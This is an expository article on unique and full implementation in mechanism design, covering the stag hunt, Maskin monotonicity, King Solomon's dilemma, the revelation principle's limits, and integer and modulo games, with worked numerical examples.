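# Unique implementation: designing rules and incentives that leave no bad equilibrium

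## Why one good equilibrium is not enough

Unique implementation is a problem in mechanism design, the part of economic theory that studies how to choose rules so that people pursuing their own interests produce the result the designer wants. Auctions, voting procedures and employment contracts are examples of such rules. A designer usually tests a set of rules by looking for an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which nobody can gain by changing only their own actions, and checking that it leads to the wanted result. But the same rules may have several equilibria, and some of them may be bad. Full implementation requires every equilibrium to be good, and unique implementation also requires that there be only one.

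The subject goes back to Leonid Hurwicz, who gave a general definition of a mechanism in 1960 and introduced incentive compatibility in 1972. As Maskin and Sjostrom (2002) recount in *Implementation Theory*, Theodore Groves and John Ledyard found rules in 1977 that make every Nash equilibrium efficient in a class of economies, and Eric Maskin then obtained general results on which goals can be met in every Nash equilibrium. Maskin's paper also dates from 1977 but wasn't published in a journal until 1999.

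### The stag hunt

A game consists of players, each player's strategies, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A strategy is a complete plan of what a player will do. In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose between stag and hare without seeing the other's choice. Catching a stag takes both hunters, but either can catch a hare alone. The first number in each cell is the first hunter's payoff.

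| | Second hunts stag | Second hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **First hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **First hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best reply to the others. If both hunt stag, a hunter who switches to hare drops from 4 to 3, so stag with stag is an equilibrium. If both hunt hare, a hunter who switches to stag drops from 3 to 0, so hare with hare is an equilibrium too. (There is also a third, in which each hunter picks stag at random with probability 3/4 and earns 3 on average.)

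Both hunters prefer the stag equilibrium, but a designer still has to worry about the hare equilibrium because hunting stag is risky. A hunter who thinks the other will hunt stag with probability *p* expects 4*p* from stag and 3 from hare, so stag is the better choice only if *p* is above 3/4. If each hunter is only 70 per cent sure the other will hunt stag, both will hunt hare, which will confirm their doubts.

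Maskin (2011), in *Nash equilibrium and mechanism design*, discusses a close relative of this game, due to Robert Aumann, in which letting the players talk first may achieve little. Each player gets 9 if both take the risky action and 7 if both play safe. If only one takes the risk, that player gets 0 and the other gets 8. Even a player who means to play safe therefore wants the other to take the risk. She will announce the risky action whatever she plans to do, so her announcement carries no information. Talk stands a better chance in the stag hunt above, but only because a hare hunter there gets 3 in any case and gains nothing by lying.

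Multiple equilibria are sometimes harmless. In Maskin's example, two players get 9 each if they both choose one action, 1 each if they both choose the other, and nothing if their choices differ. A player should choose the first action if they think the other player has more than a one-in-ten chance of choosing it, so people will probably reach the better equilibrium.

Real institutions often have bad equilibria as well as good ones. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), a survey for that year's economics prize, collects several cases. In a double auction, a buyer and a seller each name a price, and they trade at a price in between if the buyer's is higher. One equilibrium of this auction yields the largest expected gains from trade that any voluntary mechanism could yield under standard assumptions. Yet Leininger, Linhart and Radner found uncountably many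 others, some of which yield no gains at all. In auctions that sell shares of a good at a uniform price, Robert Wilson found equilibria in which bidders split the good at a very low price. Each bids high prices for any amount below his expected share, which deters the others from trying to get more. Paul Klemperer reports that such tacit collusion has plagued real auctions, including those in the British electricity market. Elections have the same weakness, because if voters all believe that a candidate cannot win, they will vote for someone else and she will lose.

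### A designer who does not know what to aim for

In the stag hunt the designer knows which result she wants, but usually the best result depends on facts that only the agents know. Maskin's Nobel lecture, *Mechanism Design* (2007), gives the example of an energy authority that must choose one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob. There are two possible states, where a state is the set of facts that determines the agents' preferences. Alice and Bob know which state holds, but the authority does not.

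| | Alice, best to worst | Bob, best to worst | Authority wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State 1** | gas, oil, coal, nuclear | nuclear, oil, coal, gas | oil |
| **State 2** | nuclear, gas, coal, oil | oil, gas, coal, nuclear | gas |

The last column shows a social choice function, a rule that gives the desired outcome for each state. The authority must find a mechanism, which consists of a set of possible messages or actions for each agent and a rule that assigns an outcome to every combination of them. Suppose the authority asks both consumers for the state and tosses a coin between oil and gas if they disagree. Alice prefers gas in both states, so she always reports state 2, while Bob prefers oil in both, so he always reports state 1. Their reports always differ, so the coin always decides and the authority gets the right fuel half the time.

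Maskin's better mechanism has Alice choose Top or Bottom while Bob chooses Left or Right:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | oil | coal |
| **Bottom** | nuclear | gas |

In state 1, Bob prefers oil to coal and nuclear to gas, so Left is a dominant strategy for him, meaning it is best whatever Alice does. Alice has no dominant strategy, but once she rules out Right, she compares oil with nuclear and picks Top, so the outcome is oil. This reasoning is called iterated dominance. It removes any strategy that is worse than another whatever the other players do, then repeats the process on the smaller game that remains. In state 2, Bottom is dominant for Alice, Bob then picks Right, and the outcome is gas. Neither state has any other equilibrium, so the authority gets the outcome it wants without knowing the state beforehand.

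### The shared lie

When the agents all know the state, and know that they all know it (economists call this complete information), an obvious recipe for achieving any goal is to ask everyone for the state and punish disagreement. *Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Moore and Repullo, 1988) describes this mechanism. If all reports agree, the designer carries out whatever the social choice function prescribes for the reported state, and if they disagree, she imposes an outcome that everyone dislikes.

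Suppose two workers know how hard a job is. Their manager wants a quota of 10 units if it is easy and 6 if it is hard. She asks both workers whether the job is easy or hard. If they agree, she sets the quota that matches their report, and if they disagree, she cancels both bonuses. Suppose the job is easy. A quota of 10 is worth 5 to each worker, a quota of 6 is worth 8, and a cancelled bonus is worth 0.

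| | Second reports "easy" | Second reports "hard" |
|---|---|---|
| **First reports "easy"** | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **First reports "hard"** | 0, 0 | 8, 8 |

Telling the truth together is an equilibrium because a worker who lies alone sees their payoff fall from 5 to 0. Lying together is also an equilibrium because a worker who tells the truth alone falls from 8 to 0. The penalty deters workers more strongly from abandoning the lie, since they would lose 8 rather than 5. With more than two possible states, the workers could agree to report any one of them, and all but one of those reports would be false.

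Softening the penalty does not solve this problem. With three or more agents, the designer can ignore a single dissenter and follow the rest, so no threat is needed. Maskin and Sjostrom point out that truth is then an equilibrium, since nobody can change the outcome alone, but that there are also many untruthful equilibria. A unanimous lie is one of them, for the same reason.

One reply is that agents looking for something to agree on will choose the truth because it stands out. Serrano (2003), in *The Theory of Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, treats this as a point in favour of such mechanisms and cites experimental evidence that people can learn to play them. Moore and Repullo find the argument suspect, chiefly because the agents may all prefer a lie. The quota example supports their objection. When the job is easy, the workers get 8 from the lie and 5 from the truth, and talking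 beforehand would make matters worse for the manager. The argument is most plausible when the agents want what the designer wants, but that is also when she needs it least.

### What the revelation principle secures

Much of mechanism design rests on the revelation principle, which can hide this difficulty. An agent's type is his private information, and a mechanism is direct if each agent simply reports a type. A direct mechanism is incentive compatible if truthful reporting is a best reply when the others report truthfully. By the revelation principle, an incentive-compatible direct mechanism can reproduce any equilibrium outcome of any mechanism. A theorist who wants the best attainable outcome therefore needs to search only among direct mechanisms.

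The proof starts with one equilibrium of the original mechanism, in which an agent of type *t* sends the message *m*(*t*). We then build a direct mechanism that treats a report of *t* as if the agent had sent *m*(*t*). If an agent of type *t* could gain by reporting another type *t′*, he could also have gained in the original mechanism by sending *m*(*t′*) instead of *m*(*t*), which is impossible in an equilibrium. So reporting truthfully is a best reply when the other agents do the same, and the outcome is the same as in the original equilibrium.

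Every step of this argument assumes that the other agents play one chosen equilibrium. It doesn't cover what happens if they play differently, and the new direct mechanism may have untruthful equilibria of its own. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences states that the revelation principle does not address multiple equilibria. Moore and Repullo observe that under complete information almost any goal is incentive compatible, because the mechanism can impose a bad enough outcome when agents' reports disagree.

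A direct mechanism can still have truth-telling as its only equilibrium. Maskin's energy mechanism becomes one if Alice's Top and Bob's Left are renamed "state 1" and Bottom and Right are renamed "state 2". It works because the outcomes when the two reports disagree are coal and nuclear, rather than the coin toss in the failed version, but the revelation principle provides no way to choose those outcomes.

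### Partial, full and unique implementation

Let *f* be the social choice function, so that *f*(θ) is the desired outcome in state θ. Let *g* be the mechanism's outcome rule, so that *g*(*m*) is the outcome when the agents play the profile *m*. The designer must use the same *g* in every state, since she cannot tell the states apart. Fix some notion of equilibrium. Then:

- *g* **partially** implements *f* if in every state θ at least one equilibrium *m* has *g*(*m*) = *f*(θ).
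- *g* **fully** implements *f* if in every state θ there is an equilibrium, and every equilibrium *m* has *g*(*m*) = *f*(θ).
- *g* **uniquely** implements *f* if in every state θ there is exactly one equilibrium *m*, and *g*(*m*) = *f*(θ).

The manager's quota scheme achieves only partial implementation, while Maskin's energy mechanism achieves partial, full and unique implementation. Implementation can also be full but not unique. If a designer wants the same outcome in every state and chooses it whatever messages people send, every combination of messages is an equilibrium, and every equilibrium produces the outcome the designer wants.

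Some goals allow several acceptable outcomes in a state. For such goals, Maskin (1999) requires full implementation, meaning that every equilibrium is optimal and every optimum arises in some equilibrium. Maskin and Sjostrom use "weak implementation" when equilibria exist and all are optimal, but some optima may never arise. Despite its name, weak implementation is much stronger than partial implementation, and it is the same as full implementation when the goal allows only one outcome in each state.

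Uniqueness matters most in work on contracts, where the designer, called the principal, cares about the actions themselves, such as whether each member of a team makes an effort. In *Contracting for Coordination* (Halac, 2025), the principal maximises the payoff she can guarantee herself across all equilibria. Under partial implementation, she instead counts on the agents to settle on the equilibrium she likes best.

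### Which equilibrium?

All three definitions depend on a solution concept, the theory of play that determines which profiles count as equilibria. The same rules can meet a definition under one solution concept and fail it under another. Suppose one hunter in the stag hunt moves first, in full view of the second. If the first goes for the stag, the second joins him, because he gets 4 from the stag and only 3 from hare. The first hunter can predict this, so he goes for the stag. But there is also a bad Nash equilibrium, in which the second hunter plans to hunt hare whatever he sees and the first therefore hunts hare as well. The second hunter's plan doesn't lower his payoff, because the first never goes for the stag. Subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes this case by requiring each player's plan to be a best reply from every point in the game onwards, including points that play never reaches.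 The sequential rules therefore have only one subgame-perfect equilibrium, although they achieve only partial implementation of the stag hunt under Nash equilibrium.

A stricter definition of equilibrium leaves the designer fewer bad equilibria to remove. It could also rule out the good one, though Maskin and Sjostrom judge that in practice stricter definitions help more often than they hurt.

When agents lack information about one another, the usual concept is Bayesian Nash equilibrium. An agent's strategy is then a plan for every type he might be. In a double auction, for example, it sets a price for each value he might place on the object. In equilibrium, each agent's plan must be best on average given his beliefs about the others. Incentive compatibility is now a real constraint, and a mechanism that satisfies it can still have untruthful equilibria.

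Every version of equilibrium assumes that players predict one another correctly. A more cautious designer may want to assume only that they are rational, and know this of each other. She then has to consider every rationalizable strategy, meaning every strategy that is a best reply to some belief about others who themselves play such strategies. Both stag and hare pass that test. So may a great deal else, even in a game with a single Nash equilibrium, as another of Maskin's examples shows. The row player chooses among a1, a2 and a3, and the column player among b1, b2 and b3. If both avoid their middle strategy, one of them gets 7 and the other nothing. Their best replies are:

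| Row player expects | Her best reply | Column player expects | His best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| b1 | a3 | a1 | b1 |
| b2 | a2 | a2 | b2 |
| b3 | a1 | a3 | b3 |

The only equilibrium is a2 with b2. But the row player may choose a1 because she expects b3. The column player would choose b3 if he expected a3, the row player would choose a3 if she expected b1, and the column player would choose b1 if he expected a1. Each of these strategies is a best response to another in the cycle, so all of them are rationalizable. A mechanism that can be solved by iterated dominance, like the one for Alice and Bob, rules out such cycles, so its designer doesn't have to assume that the players guess each other's choices correctly.

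### What the designer can change

Designers have several main instruments. They can add messages beyond a plain report of the facts, so that an agent can profit by deviating when the others settle on a lie. Maskin's 1977 approach works this way, for goals that meet a condition now called Maskin monotonicity. Designers can also attach payments to actions, including promised payments they never have to make if all goes well, such as compensation for a hunter left to hunt the stag alone. They can also set the order of moves, as in the sequential hunt.

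Designers can also choose what each agent knows. Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport (2022), in *Addressing Strategic Uncertainty with Incentives and Information*, study a principal who uses payments and information together to make one profile of actions the only rationalizable outcome. Her problem reduces to two steps. She first picks a probability distribution over rankings of the agents, and this distribution may depend on the state. She then decides, separately for each agent, how much he learns about the state and the drawn ranking.

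## Which goals can be reached in every Nash equilibrium

Extra messages can eliminate an equilibrium in which all agents tell the same lie only if some agent would gain by exposing the lie. Maskin monotonicity, a condition on the designer's goal and the agents' preferences, requires that such an agent exist whenever the lie would lead to the wrong outcome. If a goal violates this condition, no mechanism can fully implement that goal in Nash equilibrium.

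### Maskin monotonicity

Let *L*ᵢ(*a*, θ) be the set of outcomes that agent *i* likes no better than *a* in state θ, including *a* itself. Economists call this set the agent's lower contour set at *a*. A social choice function *f* is Maskin monotonic if, for every pair of states θ and θ′:

> if *L*ᵢ(*f*(θ), θ) ⊆ *L*ᵢ(*f*(θ), θ′) for every agent *i*, then *f*(θ′) = *f*(θ).

Suppose the designer wants outcome *a* in one state, and in a second state nobody prefers anything to *a* that they did not already prefer to it in the first. Then she must want *a* in the second state too, even if some people now rank *a* higher, or reorder the outcomes above it or those below it. When a goal allows several acceptable outcomes, the condition applies to each of them.

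The condition is often easier to use in its contrapositive form. If the designer wants *a* in θ but not in θ′, there must be an agent and an outcome *b* such that the agent likes *a* at least as much as *b* in θ but strictly prefers *b* to *a* in θ′. Palfrey (1995), in the survey *Implementation Theory*, calls them the test agent and the test alternative.

The energy authority's goal passes this test. The authority wants oil in state 1 but not in state 2, and Alice prefers oil to nuclear power in state 1 and the reverse in state 2. The authority's mechanism uses this change in her preference. When Alice and Bob play Top and Left, which gives oil, Alice can get nuclear power by switching to Bottom, which she wants to do only in state 2.

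Maskin changes the example so that the goal fails:

| | Alice, best to worst | Bob, best to worst | Authority wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State 1** | gas, oil, coal, nuclear | nuclear, oil, coal, gas | oil |
| **State 2** | gas, oil, nuclear, coal | nuclear, oil, coal, gas | nuclear |

Between the two states, only Alice's ranking of coal and nuclear power changes, and she likes both less than oil. Oil doesn't fall in anyone's ranking, so monotonicity would require the authority to want oil in state 2 as well.

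Every implementable goal is monotonic. To see why, suppose *g* fully implements *f*, and let *f*(θ) = *a*. Then in state θ there is an equilibrium *m* with *g*(*m*) = *a*. Because *m* is an equilibrium, agent *i* cannot get an outcome he prefers to *a* by changing only his own message, so every outcome he can reach this way lies in *L*ᵢ(*a*, θ). If *L*ᵢ(*a*, θ) ⊆ *L*ᵢ(*a*, θ′), these outcomes also lie in *L*ᵢ(*a*, θ′), and he has no reason to deviate in θ′ either. If this inclusion holds for every agent, *m* is also an equilibrium in θ′. It still leads to *a*, so full implementation requires *f*(θ′) = *a*.

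### King Solomon's dilemma

Artemov (2006), in *Imminent Nash Implementation as a Solution to King Solomon's Dilemma*, counts the biblical story among the oldest problems of implementation theory. Two women each claim to be the mother of a child. Solomon threatens to cut the child in two unless one of them gives up her claim. One does so to save the child, and he awards her the child. His trick depends on surprise, because an impostor who knew that giving up her claim would win her the child would give it up too.

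Palfrey describes the problem with two women, here called Anna and Beth, and four possible outcomes. In the last outcome, Solomon executes both women and the child.

| | Anna, best to worst | Beth, best to worst | Solomon wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anna is the mother** | Anna gets the child, Beth gets the child, child cut in two, all die | Beth gets the child, child cut in two, Anna gets the child, all die | Anna gets the child |
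| **Beth is the mother** | Anna gets the child, child cut in two, Beth gets the child, all die | Beth gets the child, Anna gets the child, child cut in two, all die | Beth gets the child |

The true mother would rather see her child given to the other woman than killed, while the impostor would rather see it killed than given to the mother. Anna ranks the outcome in which she gets the child first in both states. Beth ranks it third if Anna is the mother, but second if Beth is. Since this outcome falls in neither woman's ranking when the state changes from Anna being the mother to Beth being the mother, monotonicity requires Solomon to give Anna the child in the second state too. His goal of giving the child to its true mother therefore violates monotonicity.

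Any mechanism Solomon might try has this failure. Suppose Anna is the mother and some equilibrium gives her the child. Beth must not be able to get the child, or have it cut in two, by changing her message, since she would prefer either outcome to Anna getting the child. At most, she can cause all three to be executed. Now suppose Beth is the mother and the women send the same messages. Beth has the same options, and she again leaves the child with Anna rather than have all three executed. Solomon can make truthful reports an equilibrium by threatening to execute everyone if the women's reports disagree, but he cannot remove the equilibrium in which the impostor gets the child.

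### Maskin's theorem and his mechanism

Monotonicity is not quite enough to guarantee implementation. Maskin's second condition, no-veto power, requires the designer to accept any outcome that all agents, or all but one, rank first, so that no single agent can block what everyone else likes best. In *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality*, Maskin (1999) shows that with three or more agents, any goal that satisfies both conditions has a mechanism that fully implements it. His original proof was incomplete, and several others completed it in the 1980s.

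Every rule for dividing goods among three or more people satisfies no-veto power if each person wants more for themselves, because no two of them rank the same division first. In voting, the condition can rule out some methods. Under the Borda rule with four options, each voter gives 4 points to their first choice, 3 to their second, 2 to their third and 1 to their last. If two of three voters rank *b* first and *a* second, while the third ranks *a* first and *b* last, *a* wins by 10 points to 9. This violates no-veto power, which requires the rule to choose *b* because all but one of the voters rank it first.

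The mechanism in the proof asks each agent to announce a state, an outcome and a whole number. For a social choice function *f*, its rules are:

- Unanimity: if everyone announces the same state θ and the outcome *f*(θ), the result is *f*(θ).
- One dissenter: if all but one agent announce θ and *f*(θ), look at the outcome that the dissenter names. He gets it if he would like it no better than *f*(θ) in state θ. Otherwise the result is *f*(θ).
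- All other cases: whoever announces the highest number gets the outcome they name, with a fixed order of agents to settle ties.

If everyone announces the true state and the right outcome, anyone who deviates alone can get only outcomes they like no better than the right one, so announcing the truth is a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose everyone announces a false state θ when the true state is θ′. If *f*(θ) = *f*(θ′), the lie does not change the outcome. If not, monotonicity guarantees that there is a test agent who likes some outcome *b* no better than *f*(θ) in state θ, but prefers *b* to *f*(θ) in state θ′. He dissents and names *b*. He gets it because, according to the others' reports, he gains nothing by dissenting. Since he is in fact better off, the unanimous lie is not an equilibrium.

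The quota example shows what such a dissent might look like. Suppose a third worker joins, all three say the job is hard when it is easy, and they get the low quota of 6. As before, each extra unit costs a worker 0.75 when the job is easy. Suppose it costs 2 when the job is hard. One worker can dissent by asking for a quota of 8 and 2 more in pay. The mechanism grants his request because he would lose by it if the job were hard, since the two extra units would cost him 4. Because the job is easy, they cost him only 1.5 and he gains 0.5.

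Next, suppose one agent dissents and the result is an outcome the designer does not want. Any other agent could also dissent, which triggers the rule for all other cases, and then get their favourite outcome by announcing the highest number. The profile is therefore an equilibrium only if everyone except the original dissenter already ranks the result first. But then, by no-veto power, the designer does want that outcome, which contradicts the assumption.

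In all other cases, every agent can get their favourite outcome by announcing a high enough number. An equilibrium is therefore possible only if the outcome is already everyone's favourite, and no-veto power makes that outcome acceptable too.

Palfrey regards such mechanisms as ways to prove that a solution exists, rather than as suggestions for real organisations. Critics object most to the contest over numbers, and Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues (2022) study Nash implementation with finite mechanisms instead.

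No-veto power is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose a designer will accept any outcome that everyone likes at least as much as the status quo. This goal gives each agent a veto, yet Maskin and Sjostrom show that it can be fully implemented with three or more agents. In *Mechanism Design, Implementation Theory, and Higher Order Uncertainty*, Jain (2021) objects to the common description of monotonicity as "almost" sufficient, because "almost" has no mathematical content here.

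In 1990, Moore and Repullo gave a condition that is both necessary and sufficient for a goal to be implementable. It restricts the outcomes a dissenter can bring about. Suppose he can bring about an outcome *c*, and there is a state in which *c* is the best outcome within his reach, everyone else ranks *c* first, and the designer does not want it. If he gets *c* in that state, nobody will deviate, and the mechanism has a bad equilibrium. The designer must therefore put outcomes like *c* out of the dissenter's reach. For every harmful lie, the outcomes that remain must still give somebody a reason to expose it.

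### Goals that pass and goals that fail

The goal of choosing all weakly Pareto optimal outcomes is always monotonic. An outcome *a* is weakly Pareto optimal if no other outcome is strictly better for everyone, so for every alternative *b*, at least one agent likes *a* at least as much as *b*. If preferences change but *a* falls in nobody's ranking, that agent still likes *a* at least as much as *b*, so *a* remains weakly Pareto optimal. The goal also satisfies no-veto power, so a mechanism can fully implement it when there are three or more agents.

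The usual, stricter definition also excludes outcomes that could be improved for one person without harming anyone else. This version can fail when agents may be indifferent. Suppose one agent prefers *b* to *a* and everyone else prefers *a* to *b*. If the others become indifferent, *a* has not fallen below *b* in anyone's ranking where it was previously at least as good. But switching from *a* to *b* would now benefit one agent and hurt nobody, so *a* is no longer Pareto optimal. The problem disappears in economies where everyone always wants more of every good (Corchón, 2007, *The Theory of Implementation*).

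The Walrasian rule prescribes the allocations that competitive markets produce, where everyone buys the best bundle they can afford and supply equals demand. It narrowly fails to be monotonic. If an allocation stops being Walrasian because someone's tastes change, that person must now prefer another bundle that they can afford at the old prices. This bundle would serve as the test alternative, but it may contain more of some good than the whole economy has, in which case no mechanism can deliver it. This happens at the edge of what is feasible, for example when one person already has the entire stock of a good. The constrained Walrasian rule is monotonic because it lets people choose only among affordable bundles that do not exceed the economy's total stock.

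Leonid Hurwicz showed in 1979, as Corchón explains, that if agents' preferences can vary widely enough, a goal must accept every Walrasian allocation when it meets three conditions. The goal must be implementable in Nash equilibrium, leave everyone at least as well off as they were with their initial goods, and accept every outcome that all agents find just as good as an accepted one. So a designer who thinks the market allocation is unfair cannot exclude it without giving up one of these conditions.

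Several familiar voting rules are not monotonic. Suppose seven voters choose among A, B and C by plurality, where the option with the most first places wins. Three rank A first, two rank B first, and the last two rank the options C, B, A, so A wins with three votes. Now suppose the last two change their ranking to B, C, A. They still rank A last, so monotonicity requires A to win again, but B now wins by four votes to three. Maskin and Sjostrom report that the Borda rule also fails, as does the Copeland rule, which compares options by their results in head-to-head contests. With three or more options, dropping some of the tied winners does not fix the problem. Majority rule between two options is monotonic.

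### Goals with only one acceptable outcome

A mechanism has to meet weaker conditions under Nash equilibrium than under dominant strategies, and Laffont and Maskin (1982), in *Nash and dominant strategy implementation*, describe the results for Nash equilibrium as more encouraging. But this advantage disappears when the designer wants exactly one outcome in each state and cannot rule out any preferences. The Muller–Satterthwaite theorem (1977) applies when there are finitely many outcomes, at least three, and agents may rank them in any strict order. It shows that if a social choice function is monotonic and selects every outcome in some state, then it is dictatorial, meaning that it always selects the favourite outcome of one particular agent.

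The proof first shows that if a mechanism asked each agent for their own ranking and applied a monotonic *f* to the reports, nobody could gain by lying. Suppose an agent gets *a* by telling the truth and *b* by lying, and truly prefers *b*. Consider a third ranking, with *b* first and *a* second. Moving from the true ranking to this one does not lower *a* relative to anything, because the agent already preferred *b* to *a*, so by monotonicity *f* must prescribe *a*. Moving from the false ranking to the third one does not lower *b* either, because *b* is now at the top, so *f* must prescribe *b*. It cannot prescribe both, so no such lie exists and honesty is a dominant strategy. But by a theorem of Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, when there are three or more possible outcomes, honesty is a dominant strategy only under dictatorial rules.

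If agents may also be indifferent between outcomes, even dictatorship fails, and *f* must prescribe the same outcome in every state. If it prescribed *a* in one state and *b* in another, monotonicity would require it to prescribe both in a state where everyone ranks *a* and *b* joint first.

A designer can avoid these results if she knows something about the agents' preferences, for example, that they all want more of the same goods. She can also avoid them by accepting several outcomes in a state, as she does when her goal is weak Pareto optimality. Corchón points out that agents who disagree about which acceptable outcome they want may then fail to coordinate, and an equilibrium in which they choose their messages at random may lead to outcomes that the designer does not accept.

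### Why two agents are harder

The designer can identify a lone dissenter among three agents, but with two agents sees only that their reports differ. Suppose Alice reports θ′ and Bob reports θ. The true state may be θ, in which case Alice has deviated, or θ′, in which case Bob has. To deter both deviations, the designer needs an outcome *c* that Alice likes no better than *f*(θ) in state θ and Bob likes no better than *f*(θ′) in state θ′, but such an outcome may not exist.

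Such an outcome exists in the energy example. If Alice's choice indicates state 1 and Bob's indicates state 2, they get coal, which Bob likes less than oil in state 1 and Alice likes less than gas in state 2. Cancelling both bonuses serves the same purpose in the quota example, and in an exchange economy the designer can threaten to give both agents nothing. Moore and Repullo (1990) and Bhaskar Dutta and Arunava Sen (1991) gave the exact conditions for two agents. No-veto power helps little with two agents because it would require the designer to accept either agent's favourite outcome.

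When two agents may have any strict rankings, every weakly Pareto optimal goal that can be fully implemented is dictatorial, even if it allows several outcomes in a state. For any outcome *a*, one of the agents must be able to obtain *a* whatever the other does. If neither could, each would have a message that prevents the other from obtaining *a*. If both sent those messages, they would get some other outcome *x*, and neither could reach *a* alone. When both rank *a* first and *x* second, this would be an equilibrium, which weak Pareto optimality rules out because both prefer *a*. The same agent must have this power over every outcome. If one agent had it over *a* and the other had it over a different outcome *b*, there would be no equilibrium when the first ranks *a* top and the second ranks *b* top. One agent therefore gets their top-ranked outcome in every equilibrium.

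### Ways round the condition

Solomon can get around this problem by approximating his goal. Suppose that if Anna is the mother, he gives her the child with probability 97 per cent, and each of the other three outcomes has a probability of 1 per cent. He then offers Beth a lottery that replaces the 1 per cent chance of cutting the child in two with an extra 1 per cent chance that Anna gets it. The true mother would accept, but an impostor would refuse because she would rather see the child cut in two than given to Anna. This lottery is the test alternative that Solomon lacked. Corchón notes that when agents care about expected utility, any goal that gives every outcome some positive probability is monotonic. Hitoshi Matsushima, and Abreu and Sen, used this fact to show that designers can come arbitrarily close to almost any goal.

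A designer can also let agents move in sequence and assume that they play a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Palfrey gives an example with a committee of three. The first member always ranks the options *a*, *b*, *c*, and the second always ranks them *b*, *c*, *a*. The third ranks them *c*, *a*, *b* in state 1 and *a*, *c*, *b* in state 2. The designer wants *b* in state 1 and *a* in state 2. This goal is not monotonic, because it drops *b* in state 2 even though *b* falls in nobody's ranking. But the designer can reach it by letting the first member either choose *b* or pass, and letting the third choose between *a* and *c* if the first passes. In state 1 the third member would choose *c*, so the first chooses *b*. In state 2 the third would choose *a*, so the first passes. As in the sequential stag hunt, subgame perfection excludes the bad Nash equilibrium, in which the third member threatens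 to choose *c* in state 2 and the first therefore chooses *b*. Sequential rules can also solve Solomon's problem.

If agents can submit documents or call witnesses, they have preferences over combinations of outcomes and evidence, so a goal can be implementable even if it is not monotonic in outcomes alone. Solomon's two states look alike to Beth when she can only send messages, but they differ for her if producing a witness to the birth is easy for a true mother and hard for an impostor.

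Money helps because it adds outcomes that a true mother and an impostor rank differently. Suppose a true mother would pay up to 100 for the child and an impostor only 40. If Beth is the mother, she would rather get the child and pay 70 than lose the child to Anna, but if she is the impostor, she would rather lose the child. Allowing such payments makes Solomon's goal monotonic.

With payments, two agents can also avoid dictatorship. *Sequential Pricing Mechanisms for Surplus Division* (Funaki, Koriyama and colleagues, 2026) describes two sisters, Sophia and Victoria, who must decide whether to sell or keep a firm they have inherited. In a mechanism by Echenique and Núñez, Sophia sets prices for the options that add up to zero, and Victoria picks an option and pays Sophia its price. Suppose selling the firm is worth 6 to Sophia and nothing to Victoria, while keeping it is worth 4 to Victoria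 and nothing to Sophia. Sophia sets a price of −2 for selling and 2 for keeping, which leaves Victoria with 2 either way. Sophia gets 4 if they sell and 2 if they keep the firm, so she prefers to sell, and in equilibrium Victoria chooses to sell. If keeping the firm were worth 8 to Victoria, the prices would be −4 and 4, Sophia would get 2 from selling and 4 from keeping, and they would keep it.

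## Integer games and the search for finite mechanisms

Maskin's mechanism gives agents a reason to expose a unanimous lie. When their reports differ more widely, it uses an integer game, a contest in which whoever announces the highest number gets the outcome they name. Many economists doubt that a designer can learn anything from this game about how people would behave.

### Integer games

Suppose Alice wants gas and Bob wants oil. Each writes down a whole number, and whoever writes the higher one chooses the fuel, with ties going to Alice. The loser could always have won by writing a higher number, and so has a reason to change. The game therefore has no equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning strategies that involve no randomness.

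The game also has no equilibrium in mixed strategies, where players choose at random. If Bob never goes above some limit, Alice can guarantee a win by always writing a number at least that high, but then Bob would do better to go higher. If Bob's numbers have no limit, Alice has no best reply, because for any number she considers, some higher number would win more often.

A designer can attach an integer game to any combination of messages she wants to exclude. That combination can then be an equilibrium only if nobody would gain from winning the game.

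### Modulo games and the equilibrium they leave behind

A modulo game is a finite version of the integer game. Each agent picks a number from a short list, the designer adds up the numbers, and the remainder after division decides who gets their way. With two agents and the numbers 0 and 1, Alice might win if the sum is even and Bob if it is odd:

| | Bob picks 0 | Bob picks 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice picks 0** | gas | oil |
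| **Alice picks 1** | oil | gas |

The loser can always win by switching numbers, so there is no equilibrium in pure strategies. But if each agent chooses by tossing a fair coin, each number wins half the time and neither agent can gain by changing strategy. John Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium when players may randomise, so a finite contest cannot eliminate every equilibrium.

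An example from Jackson (1992), in *Implementation in Undominated Strategies*, shows how much harm the mixed equilibrium can do. There are two agents, four outcomes and two states:

| | First agent, best to worst | Second agent, best to worst | Designer wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State 1** | a, b, then c and d equally | a, b, d, c | a |
| **State 2** | a, b, then c and d equally | b, a, then c and d equally | c |

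Jackson's mechanism gives each agent three messages:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | c | d | d |
| **Middle** | d | a | b |
| **Bottom** | d | b | a |

In state 1, the only pure-strategy equilibria are Middle with Centre and Bottom with Right, and both give *a*. In state 2, the only one is Top with Left, which gives *c*. The mechanism therefore achieves the goal in pure strategies. But the four cells at the lower right form a modulo game, and this creates a mixed equilibrium in state 2. The first agent tosses a coin between Middle and Bottom, and the second tosses one between Centre and Right. They get *a* or *b* with equal probability, and an agent who switches to Top or Left gets *d*. Chatterji, Kunimoto and Ramos (2022) point out in *Compellingness in Nash Implementation* that both agents prefer this equilibrium to the one the designer intended.

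Jackson showed that every finite mechanism for this goal has the same defect if it works in pure strategies. To see why, consider the largest set of messages in which the other agent can answer each message with one from the same set and produce *a* or *b*. The set is not empty, because some pair of messages gives *a* in state 1. The game restricted to these messages is finite, so it has an equilibrium, perhaps a mixed one. In state 2 that equilibrium must sometimes produce *a* or *b*, since otherwise an agent could gain by switching to a message that does. It is also an equilibrium of the full mechanism, because the discarded messages can lead only to *c* or *d*, which both agents like least. The goal is Maskin monotonic, so monotonicity alone does not guarantee a finite mechanism once mixed strategies count.

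Chen and colleagues argue that mixed equilibria can matter even if real people don't randomise, citing a result that John Harsanyi published in 1973. He showed that a mixed equilibrium can be the limit of pure equilibria in similar games where players are slightly unsure of one another's preferences. Players in those games need not randomise, since each acts on small differences in taste that the others cannot see.

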